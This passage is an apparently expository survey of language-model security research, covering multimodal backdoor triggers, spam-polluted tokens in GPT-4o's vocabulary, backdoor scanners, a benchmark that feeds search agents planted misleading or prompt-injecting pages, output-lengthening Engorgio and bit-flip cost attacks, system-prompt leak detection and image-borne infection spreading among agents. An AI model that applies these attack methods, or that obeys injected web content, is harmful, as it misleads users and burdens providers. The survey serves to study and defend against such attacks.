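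The input a network relies on most isn't always the best place for a trigger. Sound matters more than video for recognising speech, yet at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a video trigger alone worked 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a sound trigger alone. In answering questions about pictures, almost all the effect came from the text trigger, and a picture trigger alone nearly always failed.

Han and colleagues also found that poisoning both inputs sometimes works less well than poisoning one, though the differences in the speech task were only about a percentage point, too small to matter much to an attacker. Networks trained with both triggers gave clearer evidence that the inputs interact. In these networks, the video trigger alone worked 73% of the time when 0.05% of the data was poisoned, but less than 1% of the time when 0.5% was. With more poisoned examples, the network had apparently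 learned to respond only to the combination.

Despite the failure of picture triggers, pictures can still activate backdoors in newer models. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept images, including versions of Gemma and Qwen. These models convert pictures and words into the same internal form. If a model already has a backdoor with a trigger word, an attacker can activate it without typing the word, by altering a picture so that its internal form resembles the word's. The attacker must know the trigger and have the model's weights, but needn't change the weights.

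### Accidental contamination

Training data can also be polluted without an attacker. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for traces of pornography and gambling spam in language models' vocabularies.

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or whole phrases. The usual way to build its vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

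Six experts labelled all the tokens with more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary, over 1,600 in total. OpenAI also used this vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5. For the other vocabularies, the team trained a language model to label the tokens using Google search results, since many of the phrases look innocent. For instance, one that means "green grass" refers to pornographic software.

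| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

Of GPT-4o's 773 polluted tokens, 459 concern gambling and 219 are sexual. The model correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones. When asked to repeat tokens, it succeeded with 96% of normal ones and 54% of polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the polluted phrases were common in the first stage of training and rare afterwards. These phrases somewhat resemble backdoor triggers because they can make the model produce nonsense, but nobody chose the phrases or the model's responses to them.

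The team estimated how much spam was in GPT-4o's training data from the order of the tokens in its vocabulary. Tokens added to the vocabulary earlier have lower numbers and tend to be more frequent. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word should appear about twice as often as the 20,000th. The team built vocabularies from public datasets, compared each token's number with its actual frequency, and fitted a median and upper and lower bounds to the relationship.

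They then applied this relationship to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and to three shorter tokens contained in it. They estimate that pages related to the actress make up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so the team checked the method by adding spam to public datasets to reproduce the same tokens.

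A phrase's presence in a vocabulary is good evidence that it was common in the text the company used to build that vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about the training data, because the company may have built the vocabulary from a different sample or cleaned the data afterwards. The absence of polluted tokens proves little if a vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens. Llama 3's polluted share of 5.8%, for example, implies that it has only about 104 long Chinese tokens in total.

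A vocabulary also cannot show who wrote the text or why. It would almost certainly not reveal a deliberate backdoor, because a trigger in 22 of 443,000 examples is far too rare to get its own token.

### From demonstrations to released models

Zhang and colleagues examined models that people already use, whereas in the backdoor papers, researchers tested networks they had infected themselves. Those demonstrations show what an attacker can do with a given kind of access. Han and colleagues' attacker only has to supply some of the data, which takes less access than controlling the training. Measuring how common backdoors are would require searching released models for them.

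*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes a difference that might help identify backdoored models. In clean language models, the effects of quantisation are spread symmetrically around zero, as expected from random rounding errors. In attacked models, they are skewed to one side and include extreme outliers. However, the researchers already knew which models were infected, and they mainly aimed to remove the backdoors.

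Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a scanner could help show how common backdoors are, but only if it rarely raises false alarms. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of infected models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 101, and about 100 of those would be clean.

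## Tests of language model services and search agents

A search agent can give dangerous answers even if nobody has tampered with its model, because it relies on whatever its search tool returns. *SafeSearch* describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### Bad pages on the live web

The team first checked how often ordinary searches return poor pages. They had GPT-4.1 write a plausible question for each of 1,000 invented users and collected up to ten Google results per question. Of the 8,933 pages, GPT-4.1 flagged 380 (4.3%) as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow, keyword-heavy articles to rank well in searches. If these pages were spread randomly across the searches, about a third of searches would return at least one. This is only a rough measure of the danger, since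 a shallow article may be accurate and a respectable site may carry false claims.

They then put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without Google results. Its answer changed in 46 cases, and most of the new answers were more favourable to risky treatments, often because of anecdotal blogs. The questions were weighted towards obscure and unsettled topics, where poor sources are more common, so the rate for everyday health questions may be lower.

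### How the simulation works

Many live pages are half true, which makes them poor test material, so the team simulated the bad pages.

A reasoning model, o4-mini, writes each test case. It makes up a situation in which someone asks a search agent a harmless question, then picks a harmful outcome and a kind of web page that might cause it. It also writes instructions for producing the page and a checklist for judging the answer. In one test case, the user asks what evidence there is that a new migraine drug called Neurozap damages the liver.

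A baseline agent based on Qwen3-8B then answered the question with and without the bad page. The team kept the case only if the harmful outcome appeared with the page and not without it. They kept 300 of 2,590 candidates, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, indirect prompt injection and misinformation.

In the test, the agent receives real Google results, five by default, followed by one bad page written by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also judges the agent's answer against the checklist. Each agent runs through the 300 cases three times, and its ASR is the share of answers that show the harmful outcome.

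Two authors checked the automated judge by labelling 200 answers by hand. One agreed with it on 96% of the answers and the other on 98%. This agreement is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the answers came from agents with an ASR of 85% to 90%, and a judge that called every answer harmful would also have matched most of the labels. Two other checks are more convincing. Five different models judged the same 500 answers and produced ASRs between 45.0% and 47.6%. When the team left out the bad page, the judge flagged only 0.81% of answers on average.

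### Results for 17 models

The simplest agent type, the search workflow, enters the user's question into Google and gives the results to the model. In a tool-calling agent, the model chooses its own searches, up to three. A deep research agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, and repeats this until it has enough material. The team tested all 17 models with the first two types and five models with deep research. Most results date from September 2025, and those for Claude from November 2025.

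| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

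For the five models tested with all three agent types, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 69% with the search workflow, 57% with tool calling and 39% with deep research. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with a higher ASR for deep research than for tool calling.

Much of the advantage of deep research seems to come from searching more. The bad page appears only in the first search, so later searches can turn up pages that contradict it. When the team forced GPT-4.1-mini's tool-calling agent to use all three of its searches, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 50%. With nine forced searches, it fell to 37%, lower than the 46% for a deep research agent that also made nine.

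Misinformation was the most effective risk in the search workflow, with an average ASR of about 73%, and prompt injection was the least effective, at about 55%. The gap was wider with deep research, where misinformation averaged about 57% and prompt injection about 11%. The choice of questions may exaggerate the gap, because Neurozap appears to be an invented drug and no real page can refute a false claim about it. A careful agent could still say the evidence is thin, but it couldn't check the claim against a better source.

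Users would struggle to notice the problem. A model rated the apparent helpfulness of the tool-calling agents' answers at 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

Adding a reminder about unreliable websites to the agent's prompt helped little. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages first worked better. This cut the attack success rate by roughly half in the two agents tested, though it caught only 44% of the bad pages. GPT-4.1-mini can therefore recognise some bad pages when that is its only task, yet it relies on them when answering a question. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, so the filter would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

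The team also examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning to find out why it resisted so well. They seem to have swapped the harmful and harmless counts for the 178 answers whose summaries didn't reflect on the search results. They report 151 of these as harmful, but the same table lists another 123 harmful answers among those whose summaries did reflect on the results, and GPT-5-mini gave only about 170 harmful answers in all 900 runs. If the counts were swapped, only 27 of the 178 answers were harmful, and reflecting on the results made little difference. Discussing whether the sources were credible is a more promising explanation, because 15% of answers were harmful when the summary did so and 35% when it didn't.

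### Why 90.5% is not an incident rate

Every test case contains a bad page. The 90.5% rate for GPT-4.1-mini was also measured on cases that the team kept because a weaker model had already failed them.

For prompt injection, that filter kept only 60 of 883 candidates. Qwen3-8B presumably resisted most of the others, so the attack success rate against it would probably have been below 10% on all 883, compared with about 90% on the 60 that were kept.

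A different baseline would also change the results. The team filtered 300 advertising cases with two baselines, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5-mini failed 27 cases, and another 108 misled only Qwen3-8B. When GPT-5-mini ran at its normal setting, the attack success rate was 31% on the 27 cases and 6% on the 108.

However, the team also restricted the tester in ways that lower the ASR. The tester may add only one page and can't tailor it to the agent. The page comes last in the results and is written without instructions to make it persuasive. Putting the page first raised the ASR for GPT-4.1-mini from 90.5% to 94.6%, and more persuasive pages also raised the ASR.

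The team describes its tests as characterising a lower bound on an agent's safety, but the attack success rate (ASR) could be well above or below the rate at which an agent would fail on the bad pages that real searches return. The restrictions make each attack milder than it could be, while the filter selects the cases in which a mild attack works.

Even in comparisons between agents, small differences in ASR mean little. GPT-4.1-mini's tool-calling agent had an ASR of 78%, 75% or 67% in different experiments, possibly because the live search results had changed. This variation makes the order of closely matched models uncertain, though GPT-5 clearly did far better than GPT-4.1-mini.

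### Tests of newer models

This benchmark seems to have no published results for models released in 2026. The closest tests concern prompt injection. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks delivered through content that browsing agents encountered succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and 0% against Claude Opus 4.6.

The figure for GPT-5.4 contrasts with Dong's tests, where GPT-5 with tool calling had an ASR of 0% for prompt injection. The DTap researchers had optimised their attacks on GPT-5.1, a closely related model, while Dong's team used the same pages for every agent. The tasks also differ, but the contrast suggests that tests which ban pages tailored to an agent can miss much of the risk.

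*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, as did 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors still got Opus 4.5 to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. Social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates an agent through conversation, still works on recent models. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker in *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), the attack success rate was 11.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 34.8% for GLM 5.3 Flash. None of these figures measures how newer models handle misinformation in search results, which was the most effective risk in 2025.

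Other researchers have tested search agents with harmful requests instead of harmless ones. *When Search Goes Wrong* presents an automated way to write questions that get past the safety filters of models with web search. In a 2026 paper also called *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found that search agents are more likely to produce harmful output than the same kind of model without search.

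### Attacks on computing cost

An inference cost attack makes a model use far more computation than a normal request needs, which harms the company that runs the model and its other customers. The easiest way is to keep the model generating text instead of ending its answer.

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it may produce a special token that ends the answer. If the probability of this is always 0.5%, answers average 200 tokens. If an attacker cut the probability to 0.01%, answers would average 10,000 tokens with no length limit, and about 90% would reach a limit of 1,024.

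Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, generated short, mostly incoherent prompts that make a model unlikely to produce the token that ends its output. They tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, and reported outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer than normal. For Samantha, a chat model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average length rose from 314 to 3,952. LLaMA-2-7B's outputs had less room to grow, because ordinary prompts already produced an average of 819 tokens with a limit of 1,024.

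The attack works less well when the model chooses its words more randomly, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. With StableLM, 98% of answers reached the length limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% did at 0.7. Adding a plain request for a long answer raised the 33% to 83%. Many services also let users set the temperature.

These are white-box results, so they mainly apply to services that run openly available models. Dong and Zhang's team also tried the prompts on models the attacker doesn't know, but says this needs more systematic study.

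They tested the attack's effect on a service by running StableLM on rented Hugging Face servers with one to four graphics processors. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, caused long delays for the others, whose requests had to wait in a queue. The number of requests the server completed per minute fell almost to zero. This result applies best to small services, because a large provider could spread the load over many more machines and limit each customer's use.

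The team tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but it rejected too many genuine prompts. They also considered blocking users whose answers are unusually long. This would block some innocent users, and attackers could evade it by varying their behaviour. A provider can always limit the damage by lowering the maximum answer length, but this would cut off some legitimate answers.

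The attacker also has to pay for the extra tokens on services that charge by length. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this cost by flipping bits in the model's weights, which lengthens the answers to everyone's prompts. It changes only the weights that set the end token's score, so the probabilities of all other tokens stay the same relative to one another, which helps to keep the text readable. On ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, one to four flips made the answers to between 90% and 100% of test prompts reach the limit of 2,048 tokens.

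Yan and Li's team compared bit flips with Engorgio prompts on three models. On Vicuna-7B, 90% of answers reached the length limit with bit flips, compared with 10% with Engorgio prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were much closer, at 98% and 89%. The original Engorgio tests had a 60% success rate on Vicuna with a shorter limit, so the result depends partly on the settings. The bit-flip attacker also needs much more access. Besides knowing the weights, they must run a program on the same physical server and flip exactly the right bits.

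The team tested two defences on three models. With further training before the attack, 81% to 94% of answers still reached the limit. Restricting weights to their original range reduced the rate to 79% on one model and had almost no effect on the other two. The team did not test methods that detect altered weights, which they consider computationally demanding for large models, but they recommend regular integrity checks. Since the attack changes only one small, known set of weights, comparing that set with a stored copy might detect it with little computation.

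### Prompt leaks and infected agents

Some of the overlong answers in the bit-flip tests revealed system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a leak before the model writes anything. They trained a linear classifier on hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request.

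On three open models, the classifier generally had an AUROC above 0.9, even with system prompts and attacks that were new to it. This means that, more than 90% of the time, it gives a request that leads to a leak a higher score than one that doesn't. Guessing would do so half the time. The method can catch a translated leak, which a filter that looks for the original wording would miss. The team calls the signal an "intent", but the result shows only that leaks can be predicted from the model's internal state.

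The classifier needs access to the model's internal state, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *The Model's Tell* (2026) looks for a warning signal that doesn't require this access. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) extends the search for internal signs to agents exposed to injected instructions.

When agents work together, an attack on one can spread to the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, simulated 128 agents that share images and talk in random pairs. The attacker plants an altered image in one agent's memory, designed so that agents retrieve it often, pass it on and produce harmful output. If r is the share of infected agents, a simple model of the spread is

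dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

where β is the chance that an infected agent infects its partner and γ is the chance that it recovers in a given round. The infection dies out if β is less than 2γ.

The Cowpox defence runs on only a few agents. When one of them detects a harmful image, it creates a harmless "cure" image that agents retrieve in preference to the harmful one. The cure spreads the same way the infection does, which lowers the infection rate β and raises the recovery rate γ. With four protected agents, at most 3% of agents were infected after 50 rounds, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence.

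Most agents still caught the infection before they recovered. All the tests used one simulated environment in which every agent ran the same model. The team also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker built a new harmful image from the cure. This attack caused a second, smaller outbreak.
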